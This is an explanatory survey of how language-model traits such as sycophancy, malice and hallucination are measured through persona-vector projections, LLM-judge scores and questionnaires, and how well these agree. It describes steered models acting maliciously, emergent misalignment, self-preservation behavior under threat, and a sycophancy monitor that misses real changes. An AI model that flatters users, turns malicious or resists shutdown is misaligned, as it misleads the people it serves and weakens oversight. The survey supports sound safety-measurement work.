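# Agreement between trait projections, judged behavior and self-reported traits in language models

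## What are the three measurements, and how is their agreement calculated?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its text often has a recognizable character. For example, one model's answers flatter users, another's correct them bluntly, and a third's cite invented sources. Researchers call these tendencies traits. Safety research concentrates on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), malice (which many papers call "evil") and proneness to hallucination (stating made-up things as fact). Research that borrows from psychology mostly uses the Big Five, the most common description of human personality, which consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

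Researchers can measure a trait in a language model in three ways. They can calculate how far the model's internal state leans toward the trait as it runs. They can have a judge, usually a second language model, rate what the model writes. Or they can give the model a personality questionnaire and score its answers. Users encounter the model's behavior, but measuring behavior requires generating and rating a lot of text. The internal measurement and the questionnaire take less work, so developers would like to use them as substitutes. That only makes sense if they agree with behavior, and agreement can be defined in several ways.

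The kind of model under study also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1 supplies the name and then continues with loosely related web text, while Tülu 3 answers in two sentences. Tülu 3 is a chat model, which means developers trained it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this further training as teaching a base model, which can voice many characters, to play one in particular. A fine-tune is a model that has had additional training on a chosen dataset, and that training may change its traits whether or not anyone intended it.

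### Projections

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and after each layer the token is represented by a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called an activation. Some traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations, called trait directions. For example, shifting the activation along the sycophancy direction while the model writes makes the text more sycophantic, and shifting it the opposite way makes the text less so. This intervention is called steering. Researchers call a trait direction a persona vector when they obtain it by subtracting one average activation from another.

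As Lambert describes it, the recipe for a chat model begins with a short description of the trait. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message), with one prompt in each pair promoting the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. The researcher records the activations at one layer, averages them over the tokens of each answer and then over all the answers of each kind, and subtracts the trait-suppressing average from the trait-promoting one.

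Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, followed this procedure for eight traits in a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For empathy, they used one prompt to request compassion and active listening and an opposite prompt to request detachment and bare facts. Five such pairs, each used with 40 questions, gave 400 answers. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers kept trait-promoting answers only if they scored above 50 and trait-suppressing answers only if they scored below 50. This filter removes answers in which the model ignored its instructions, but it also makes the direction depend partly on a judge's scores, so projections and judge scores are not entirely independent measurements.

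Base models need a different setup because they have not learned to obey system prompts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed trait directions through the training of the open model OLMo-3. They wrote third-person descriptions of a man named Alex, malicious in one version and kind in the other, and had the base model continue sentences about him, such as one in which he finds his neighbor's lost wallet. The filtering and the subtraction stayed the same.

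A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the trait-promoting answers averaged (4, 5), and the trait-suppressing answers averaged (1, 1). The trait direction is v = (3, 4), and its length |v| is √(9 + 16) = 5. The projection of a new activation h is a single number:

p = (h · v) / |v|

For h = (2, 1), the product h · v is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so p = 10 / 5 = 2. The suppressing average projects to 1.4 and the promoting average to 6.4, so the new activation lies only 12% of the way from the first to the second. The different activation (−2, 4) also gives p = 2. A projection keeps only the part of the activation that runs along v, which in a real model leaves out most of it. When Lu and colleagues mapped hundreds of characters in three chat models, the main dimensions along which the characters differed accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation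 in activations on ordinary chats.

Dividing by |v| keeps a trait from getting large projections just because its two sets of prompts were far apart, but it does not put traits on a common scale. Karny and colleagues, who use the same formula, found that the ranges of raw projections still differed widely across traits. They rescaled the projections to run from −1 to 1 by dividing by the most extreme values that purpose-written prompts could produce. They also noticed that shorter prompts gave larger projections than longer ones with equivalent content.

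Researchers also have to choose a layer. Karny and colleagues had a language model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five requested strengths, and picked layer 20 of 26, where projections followed the requested strength most closely on average. Other studies choose the layer where steering works best.

What a projection measures depends on where in the text the activation is read. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options: the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. At the last prompt token, the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet written anything, so a projection there is a forecast. Karny and colleagues read the activation even earlier, at the end of the system prompt, before the user has asked a question. A projection averaged over the response comes from the same text that the judge will rate. Ma, Zhang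 and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that response averages carry a stronger signal than readings from prompt tokens, as one would expect. But a high correlation between response-averaged projections and judge scores shows only that the model's internal state matches the text it is producing, not that the behavior could have been predicted in advance.

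A trait also has no single correct direction. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three evil directions for OLMo-3, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. Every pair had a cosine below 0.5, although all three directions steered the model toward malice. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so the three methods do find something, but each finds something somewhat different. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for 388 traits. Directions for the same trait, built from different pairs of fictional characters, had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions of different traits. Two studies that both project onto "the sycophancy direction" may therefore measure related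 but distinct quantities.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) finds the trait direction by linear regression instead of by subtracting averages. It uses characters with graded Big Five scores, averages the activations of all characters with the same score, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the activation. The model's weights serve as the trait direction. This method uses the whole range of a trait instead of its two ends, but it requires characters that already have scores.

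### Judge scores

A judge score is a rating of how strongly a response shows a trait. In the OLMo-3 study, the judge was GPT-4.1-mini. It received a prompt with a definition of the trait, the situation and the model's continuation, and was asked to return a number from 0 to 100, or a refusal label if the model had declined to continue. In one case, a steered OLMo-3 finished a sentence about Alex's business competitors by having him kill them, and the judge rated the continuation 89.5 for evil and, separately, 61.6 for coherence. Ma and colleagues average over all the integers from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the judge model assigns it, instead of using only the number the judge prints.

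The meaning of these scores depends on how well they match human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of responses, and the people agreed with the judge in 109 of 120 comparisons and 173 of 190, or 91% in both cases. However, every pair consisted of one response that the judge had scored below 20 and one that it had scored above 70, so a judge that could only distinguish open cruelty from ordinary kindness would pass this test. The result supports using the judge to detect large changes, such as those from strong steering, but gives little reason to trust smaller differences, such as that between a 40 and a 55.

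Judges agree less with people on finer comparisons. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two judge models score the same 300 responses for quality. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The judges' correlations with the average human score were 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both judges are small, old models, and quality is not a character trait, so these figures don't estimate how closely a current judge would agree with people about malice. The disagreement is smaller, but still present, with stronger judges and behavioral traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations between people and judges from 0.14 to 0.60 on single responses, depending on the trait, and higher correlations after averaging by model.

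A judge can give repeatable scores without being accurate. Tiwari's judges gave exactly the same score on all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, but agreed poorly with people. Repeatable judges can also disagree with each other. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment (broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples), Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 94% of its scores exactly over three runs, but its rank correlation with the other judge was only 0.60. Repeatability itself varied with the task in the tests of *Rating Roulette* (2025), and on one common benchmark the most consistent judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in just 61.3% of cases.

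### Questionnaire scores

Personality questionnaires consist mostly of Likert items, which are short statements, such as "I worry about things", that the respondent rates on a scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait. For example, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism. Before averaging the answers, the researcher replaces each answer x to a reverse-keyed item with 6 − x. If a model answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool", the 2 becomes 4, and the model's self-report score for neuroticism is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4.

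Longer questionnaires average answers in tiers. The 100-item HEXACO inventory that *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) gave to language models has four items per facet and four facets per factor, so each factor score is an average of 16 answers.

The reversal step is simple, but researchers still make mistakes with it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models standing in for human survey respondents, found that an earlier analysis had compared human answers that were already reversed with model answers that were not. On reverse-keyed items, this put a person and a model with the same favorable attitude at opposite ends of the scale, and it roughly doubled the apparent difference between people and models on those items.

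Reverse-keyed items are there for a reason. Respondents may lean toward one end of the scale whatever the item says, and a questionnaire made up only of forward-keyed items cannot tell this habit from the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two with a simple model of an answer:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

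Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the lean, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the lean shifts both in the same direction. If the midpoint is 3 and a model averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones before any reversal, half the difference plus the midpoint gives a trait level of 3.5. Half the sum minus the midpoint gives a lean of 1. The forward-keyed items alone would have given the model a neuroticism score of 4.5 instead of 3.5.

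Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 chat models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who scored high on the forward-keyed items tended to score low on the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The lean toward high or low answers regardless of an item's content accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The lean was weaker in the more capable models but still present.

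This undermines the usual check on a questionnaire, which is whether its items go up and down together, because a shared lean produces that pattern as easily as a shared trait does. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks, Meyer and colleagues could predict how reliable an instrument would look on language models almost entirely from its share of items where the trait and the lean push the answer in opposite directions. Equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cancel the lean out of the average, but the models' scores then bunch near the middle of the scale, with few real differences left to correlate with other measures.

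### What a correlation is taken over

Researchers usually measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, r. It is 1 when the paired values lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation. To correlate projections with judge scores, a researcher must pair the numbers, and there are several options for what each pair describes.

Each data point in a correlation can represent a single response, a prompt, a fine-tune or a whole model. For a response, it pairs the projection averaged over that response with the judge's score. For a prompt, it pairs the projection at the last token with the average score of the responses that followed. For a fine-tune, it usually pairs the shift in projection with the shift in judge score, both relative to the original model. Questionnaires are normally compared across whole models, since a self-report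 score describes a model and not any one thing it wrote. These correlations measure different relationships and may differ. For example, a questionnaire could rank models well by average sycophancy but be useless for telling which of one model's answers is sycophantic. Averages also contain less noise than single responses, so correlations between models tend to look stronger.

Most problems in calculating agreement come from mixing differences between responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts. Suppose a model writes three responses under a neutral prompt, with projections 0, 1 and 2 and judge scores 10, 20 and 10. It writes three more under a prompt that demands malice, with projections 8, 9 and 10 and judge scores 80, 90 and 80. The correlation is zero within each group but about 0.97 over all six responses.

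The pooled correlation of 0.97 and the within-condition correlations of zero are both correct. The pooled correlation shows that the malicious prompt raised both the projection and the judge score, which is useful for detecting malicious prompts. It is not evidence that the projection can identify the worse of two responses to the same prompt. It also rests on less evidence than it seems to, because six responses under two prompts amount to little more than two data points, and any two groups far apart on both measures will produce a correlation near 1 or −1.

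The correlation within each condition can even have the opposite sign to the pooled correlation. If the judge scores had been 20, 15 and 10 under the neutral prompt and 90, 85 and 80 under the malicious one, the correlation inside each group would be −1 and the pooled correlation would still be about 0.95. This is Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than researchers suppose, especially when they draw conclusions about individuals from patterns across a population. Pooling can also mislead in less obvious cases. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, a study of gene-expression measurements, simulated between 10 and 100 groups with no internal correlation and found that differing averages in just two of them could produce pooled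 correlations from −0.56 to 0.48.

The remedy is to subtract each group's average from its members' scores on both measures and correlate what is left. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a technique of this kind, which estimates a single slope for all individuals while letting each have its own average. For language models, the "individual" would be a prompt or a model, and the observations would be its responses.

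### What noise does to a correlation

Imperfect measurement makes related traits look less strongly related than they are. Psychologists rate a measurement by its reliability, which *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) defines for this purpose as how consistently the measurement ranks individuals. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.37.

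Differences in reliability can bias a comparison between projections and questionnaires. Suppose both would track behavior equally well if measured without noise, but the projection has a reliability of 0.9 and the questionnaire 0.6. The projection will correlate more strongly with behavior only because its scores are less noisy. Noise in the judge's scores also limits the correlation. If those scores have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with them at only about 0.77.

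An instrument's reliability also depends on how much the individuals it measures differ. In its simplest form, reliability is the variance between individuals divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With an error variance of 1, a group whose true scores have a variance of 9 gives a reliability of 0.9. A more uniform group with a variance of 1.5 gives 0.6, with the same instrument and the same error. Hedge and colleagues warn about this in laboratory tasks on which nearly everyone behaves alike, and the warning also applies naturally to chat models. Developers train them all toward the same helpful manner, and *PERSONA* (2026) reports that an unmodified chat model already scores near the ceiling on traits such as dependability. Where models barely differ, a weak correlation may reflect the lack of differences more than a fault in either measurement.

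One can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which turns 0.37 back into 0.5. But the corrected values can vary widely. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, where the true correlation was 0.80, they ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. It is safer to report the reliabilities next to the raw correlation.

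### Rank, level and stability

Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly and still differ in level. If people give three responses 10, 20 and 30 and a judge gives them 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is 1, but every judge score is 20 points too high. Tiwari therefore reports two kinds of figure. The Pearson correlation and the rank-based Spearman correlation measure whether the judge and people put responses in a similar order. The mean absolute error and the average signed error measure whether they give similar scores. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were off by 27.71 points on average, and its average signed error was 23.04 points too high, so most of its error in level came from scoring responses too high.

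The level of a judge's scores matters whenever someone sets a threshold, such as counting any response above 50 as malicious. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their work on malice with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each prompt format, the trait directions built with the two judges were nearly identical, but the judges' scores differed. Dialogues steered with the dialogue-based direction averaged about 20 for evil under GPT-4.1-mini and about 48 under DeepSeek.

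Projections have no natural level. A projection of 2 is high or low only relative to the same model's projections under other prompts, and it can't be compared directly with another model's projections because each model's activations have their own scale. A projection and a judge score can therefore be compared in level only after one is calibrated to the other. Ma and colleagues do this by locating a neutral prompt between the trait-suppressing and trait-promoting averages. In the two-dimensional example above, an activation 12% of the way from the end with a judge score of 10 to the end with a judge score of 90 would receive 10 + 0.12 × 80 = 19.6. The result is on the judge's scale because it is calculated from judge scores, which also builds in some of its agreement with the judge.

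Stability under rewording is separate from both. Ma and colleagues mainly criticize questionnaires because small changes in wording, which should make no difference, shift a model's trait scores. They find their own method much more stable. A score that changes with every paraphrase has low reliability and cannot correlate strongly with anything. But a stable projection can still be wrong, and only a comparison with what the model goes on to write can show whether it is correct.

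## Do projections track judged behavior when a chat model's prompt changes?

Most research on this question builds on *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted trait directions for malice, sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers can test such directions against behavior by changing the prompt and checking whether the projection rises and falls with the trait, or by fine-tuning the model and checking whether both shift together. For prompt changes, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues report in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) that the 2025 directions can be used to monitor and alter how strongly a model expresses a trait. For fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues report that training can push a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. Neither paper gives a correlation coefficient, so other experiments are needed to measure how strong the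 agreement is.

### An experiment with economic games

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applied the method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The model played six games from experimental economics. In the Dictator Game, for example, it receives $100 and chooses how much to give to a partner who has no say. Sun and Zhang ran each game under eleven conditions: five instructions that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest, and no instruction. For every response they recorded a judge score for altruism, the projection averaged over the response, and the decision itself, such as the number of dollars given.

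In each game, instructions to be altruistic raised both the judge scores and the projections. The games in which those instructions produced the highest-rated answers also had the largest projections. Instructions to be selfish, however, gave much the same scores and projections as no instruction. Most of the agreement between the two measures therefore comes from the contrast between altruistic instructions and everything else. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be selfish in these games by default, or that selfishness may have its own direction that the altruism direction doesn't capture.

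The same judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, selected the responses used to compute the direction, rated altruism in the games and extracted the decisions. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that the three measures may therefore share its biases.

Of the three measures, the model's decisions are the hardest to influence with appealing language, and they did not always follow the judge's scores. Sun and Zhang checked this by steering the model. Adding the altruism direction at moderate strength raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55, so the direction clearly affects choices. But in a game where the model decides how much to pay a partner it has harmed, the strongest steering tripled the judge's ratings and raised the payment by only 50%. Steering toward forgiveness made the model's choices less forgiving in several games, even as the judge's ratings rose. When a partner had previously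 betrayed the model, the steered model wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30, and the judge rated this as highly forgiving.

Strong steering also damages a model's output, and Sun and Zhang saw more mismatches between stated reasoning and final choice at extreme steering strengths. The forgiveness results come from a moderate range, though, so damage is probably not the whole explanation. A projection can agree with a judge because both depend on how the text sounds. When a task also requires the model to act, that agreement may not extend to its actions.

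### Differences between prompts

The comparison of eleven conditions uses only their averages, so it gives no correlation within each condition. Few studies report one. The available evidence suggests that prompts account for much of the variation.

The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who studied a direction they call the Assistant Axis. It points from the average of many role-played characters toward the model's default assistant character, so a low projection means that the model has moved away from its usual manner. They collected 15,000 user messages from long conversations and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Then they fitted a regression that predicted the projection of the model's next response from the embedding alone. Across three chat models, R² was between 0.53 and 0.77. (R² is the share of the variation in a measure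 that a fitted model accounts for, and for a straight line with one predictor it is the square of the correlation.)

The user's latest message alone could thus predict more than half of the variation in projections. The remaining 23% to 47% includes the effect of earlier turns, the randomness of text generation and any information in the message that the embedding missed. If judge scores depend on the message to a similar extent, the messages could account for almost all of a high pooled correlation.

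Lu and colleagues also tested whether a projection predicts later behavior. They created 2,750 conversation openings by combining 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, and recorded the projection of the model's first response in each. They then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful requests and had a judge determine how often the model's next response was harmful. The further the first response lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often harmful answers followed, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Even across different prompts, the projection accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harm.

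Part of the shortfall arises because the axis measures how far the model has moved from the assistant character, and that move can be benign. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. High projections, those near the assistant end, rarely preceded harm, so a developer could take some reassurance from them. If the projection were low, the developer would need to look more closely at which character the model had adopted.

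The usual way of choosing a layer also favors differences between groups. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of risky behavior in models under threat to their survival, projected responses onto a self-preservation direction. It followed the 2025 paper in using layer 20 and checked the choice by measuring the distance between the average projections of different groups of responses. Of the five layers it compared, from 4 to 20, layer 20 separated the groups most, and the layers closest to it gave similar results. This is a sensible way to choose a layer for telling groups apart, but that layer may not be the best one for ranking responses within a group.

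### Prompts that request a trait at five strengths

Karny and colleagues tested whether projections track how strongly a system prompt requests a trait. A projection that only distinguished a malicious prompt from a kind one would have limited use, because anyone can read the prompt. For each trait, they fitted a straight line between the requested strength of their 25 system prompts, from 1 to 5, and the projection at each prompt's last token.

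| Trait | R² | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 | about 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The first row is impressive for three-sentence prompts that another language model wrote on request. These figures are slightly optimistic because Karny and colleagues had used the same prompts to pick the layer.

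The larger problem is that the chat model did not write any responses in this test. The test compared the projection with the requested trait level, so a high R² means that the model's internal state reflects the request, but it doesn't show whether the model would act on it. A model might represent a request for toxicity accurately and then refuse it, which would produce a high projection and a low judge score.

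Projections tracked judged behavior only weakly for hallucination. Karny and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of eliciting hallucination consistently, and suggest that refusals may have left fewer usable examples for the safety-related traits. A more basic reason may also be that asking a model to hallucinate doesn't produce ordinary hallucination, whereas asking it to be formal does produce formal writing. Ordinary hallucination is an error, while inventing facts on request is closer to writing fiction. A direction built from such prompts may represent deliberate invention, and may not be active when a model gives a wrong date by mistake.

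The distinction between requested and actual behavior also matters for the user study in the same paper. Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits before talking to it. Karny and colleagues treated the projections as the correct answers and found that the users' predictions differed significantly from them for 11 of 15 traits. They conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but without judge scores for the chatbots' replies, the disagreement could be due to errors in the projections as much as to errors by the users.

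### Human ratings of fictional characters

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* uses human ratings instead of a judge. The ratings come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The study built directions for 385 of these scales in the chat model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct.

The first question was whether traits relate to one another in the model as they do in people's minds. For each of the 73,920 pairs of traits, the researchers calculated how strongly human ratings of the two traits correlate across 2,000 characters, and how similar the model's directions for the two traits are. For warmth and friendliness, the human value is high if people rate warm characters as friendly too, and the model's value is high if its two directions nearly coincide. The correlation between the two sets of values, called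 a Mantel correlation, was 0.77. It was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs from clusters of near-synonyms, which any model that knows what the words mean would get right.

The directions came from prompts that named both a trait and a character known for it, so the model might only have been recalling what people have written about famous characters. The researchers checked this on 220 traits for which every version of the prompt worked. The Mantel correlation was 0.775 with character names and 0.635 with the trait word alone, so the names help, but most of the structure is present without them.

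A good match between these two lists is evidence that the directions represent the traits they are labeled with. It has little bearing on whether a projection tracks behavior, because the directions could have exactly the right relations to one another and still be of little use for measuring how warm a particular response is.

The researchers took 256 characters that they had not used to build the trait directions, collected at least 300 words of each one's dialogue, and ran the dialogue through the model. They then correlated each character's average activation with each trait direction, instead of projecting it. This gave every character a profile of 385 values, which they compared with the character's profile from human ratings. The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.33 over all traits and 0.40 over the 195 traits whose directions had best matched the human structure. On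 those 195 traits, the correlation was positive for 93% of characters and above 0.5 for 35%.

This is a demanding test, because the dialogue contains almost no trait words and is a different kind of text from the one used to find the directions. Still, the drop from 0.77 to 0.40 is large. Noise in the human ratings probably explains little of it, since random halves of the raters gave similar results. The characters with negative correlations suggest instead that the measurement picks up how a character speaks, while people rate the character on the whole story, including what the character does. Little John speaks bluntly, so his lines scored as cold and self-interested, but people rate him as a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk made him score as studious.

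The gap is similar to the one Sun and Zhang found between forgiving words and forgiving choices. The dialogue test has two further limits. The model was reading other people's lines, not writing its own. The correlations also run across traits within one character, so they show how well the method recovers the relative strength of that character's traits, such as more brave than patient, but not whether it would rank 256 characters correctly on bravery.

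### How selection builds in agreement

Some agreement between projections and judge scores follows from how researchers construct trait directions. The trait-promoting responses always have a higher average projection than the trait-suppressing ones, because the direction is defined as the difference between their averages. In the two-dimensional example above, the averages projected to 6.4 and 1.4, and the gap of 5 is the length of the trait direction. Any two sets of responses would show such a gap, even if they differed only in length or topic.

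Lu and colleagues, who built directions for 240 traits, kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of prompts produced judge scores at least 50 points apart. For every trait they kept, both the projection and the judge score were therefore certain to distinguish at least some of the trait-promoting responses from the trait-suppressing ones. This guarantees a positive correlation between the two measures over those same responses. Independent evidence can come only from new prompts or from differences among responses to the same prompt.

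The filter removed hardly any traits, so it should have distorted the results very little. Lu and colleagues retained 239 dimensions for one model and 240 for the other two, which implies that at most one trait failed in any model. Ten pairs is an easy requirement to meet when a model has written at least 2,400 responses per trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* set a stricter requirement, keeping only responses that the judge scored above 70 or below 30, and its filters reduced 414 traits to 385.

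The traits that fail tend to be undesirable ones, since developers train chat models to avoid them. The same study found that prompting with the trait word alone suppressed the model's answers for negative traits, which is why it used fictional characters. Safety researchers care most about these traits. If a study drops malice because the model will not act maliciously on request, the average agreement over the remaining traits may overstate the agreement for malice. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) takes a more informative approach, extracting directions for 53 traits and classifying each by how the model's responses change as steering gets stronger, so that resistance to a trait is reported as a result.

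Selecting extreme responses also inflates correlations in a way that depends only on the spread of the scores. If r is the correlation among ordinary responses, and the selected responses have judge scores with a standard deviation k times as large, the new correlation is:

r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

This assumes a linear relation with the same scatter at every score. With r = 0.5 and k = 2, the correlation rises to 1 / √1.75, or about 0.76, but the projection is no more accurate for any single response. Prompts with explicit instructions to show a trait also raise the correlation, even without a filter, because they produce very high and very low scores that would be rare in ordinary use.

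### Sycophancy has several directions

Most of the difficulties so far apply to any trait. Sycophancy adds another, because the word covers several behaviors, and a model may represent each of them differently.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a user's true claim) and sycophantic praise (flattering the user, whatever the answer). If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, a model could call the user brilliant and then give the correct answer, or accept the wrong answer without any flattery. To avoid confusing sycophancy with ignorance, the researchers used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no view. They built a direction for each behavior from arithmetic problems and simple facts, then compared the directions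 at different depths of Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, so the model represented agreement there without distinguishing whether the user was right. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both, with cosines below 0.2 in all layers. When the researchers steered the model by adding any one of the directions, the rate of that behavior changed strongly and the rates of the other two changed very little. They found similar results in models from other developers.

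Given these findings, a projection onto "the sycophancy direction" read from an early layer will rise whenever the model agrees with a user, even if the user is right. If the prompts used to find the direction asked for flattery, the projection may not rise when a model accepts false claims without flattering the user. The judge's score similarly depends on which behaviors its instructions mention. A projection that tracks agreement and a judge that mainly penalizes praise could therefore disagree even if each measures its own target accurately.

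Vennemeyer and colleagues used simple synthetic data in which praise was added as extra phrases, so real conversations may be less clear-cut. Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the claim is true, so the direction that separates them may partly represent falsehood in general. The researchers leave open how it relates to honesty and deception.

Sycophancy can also change without much movement along the direction meant to represent it. Kelkar and colleagues built a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 labeled questions and compared it with ready-made directions for three critical roles: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. On 300 philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion, they measured how much more probability the model gave to the user's answer than to the alternative. Steering toward the critical roles reduced this preference 68% as much as steering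 with the purpose-built direction in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. But the role directions were almost at right angles to the sycophancy direction, with absolute cosines below 0.17.

In Gemma those cosines were zero or slightly positive, so adding the role directions left the projection onto the sycophancy direction unchanged or slightly higher at that layer, even though the model became less sycophantic. A monitor that read only that projection would have shown no change or a slight increase in sycophancy. The result is more convincing for Gemma than for Qwen, where random directions of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average. Kelkar and colleagues steered the models rather than varying their prompts, but asking a model to play devil's advocate might well change its behavior through a similar mechanism.

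### Sycophancy that develops during the answer

A projection at the end of the prompt can only detect what is already determined before the model starts to write. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) examined when sycophancy begins in four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In each test conversation, a user discussed a topic for several turns, often with some personal stake in it, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. The model usually answered these questions correctly without such pressure.

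The researchers looked for sentences in a model's reasoning that committed it to the user's answer. To test a sentence, they had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If including the sentence lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points, they called the sentence a sycophantic anchor. In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested a wrong answer that involved tidal waves. The model reasoned correctly for four sentences, then mentioned the village in the fifth and began to favor the user's answer.

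Duszenko and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. They also trained regressors to predict how strongly the model favored the correct answer over the user's answer at the end of each sentence. A linear regressor works like a projection onto a direction fitted to the data, while a nonlinear one can combine activations in more complicated ways.

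| Model | Probe accuracy at end of prompt | Probe accuracy at anchor | R², linear | R², nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Accuracy rose by 8.5 to 17.8 points from the end of the prompt to the anchor. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not determine sycophancy in advance. This seems right for the Llama model, where accuracy at the end of the prompt was barely above guessing. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy at the end of the prompt was 68.3%, well above guessing and most of the way to the 76.8% at the anchor, so part of its sycophancy was detectable before it began to reason. For both models, a reading of the prompt alone misses some sycophancy, as would tools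 like the one Karny and colleagues designed, which reads only the system prompt. Since the anchors mostly occurred early in the reasoning, a monitor that took readings as the model wrote could still catch many of them before the final answer.

The regression results set a rough limit on what to expect from projections. A nonlinear regressor reached the highest R², 0.74, while the linear ones reached only 0.14 to 0.46, even though the researchers fitted them to this task. A persona vector is also linear and has not been fitted to the outcome, so it would be surprising if it did much better here. These regressors predict the model's own preference between two answers, not a judge score, so agreement with a judge could be higher or lower.

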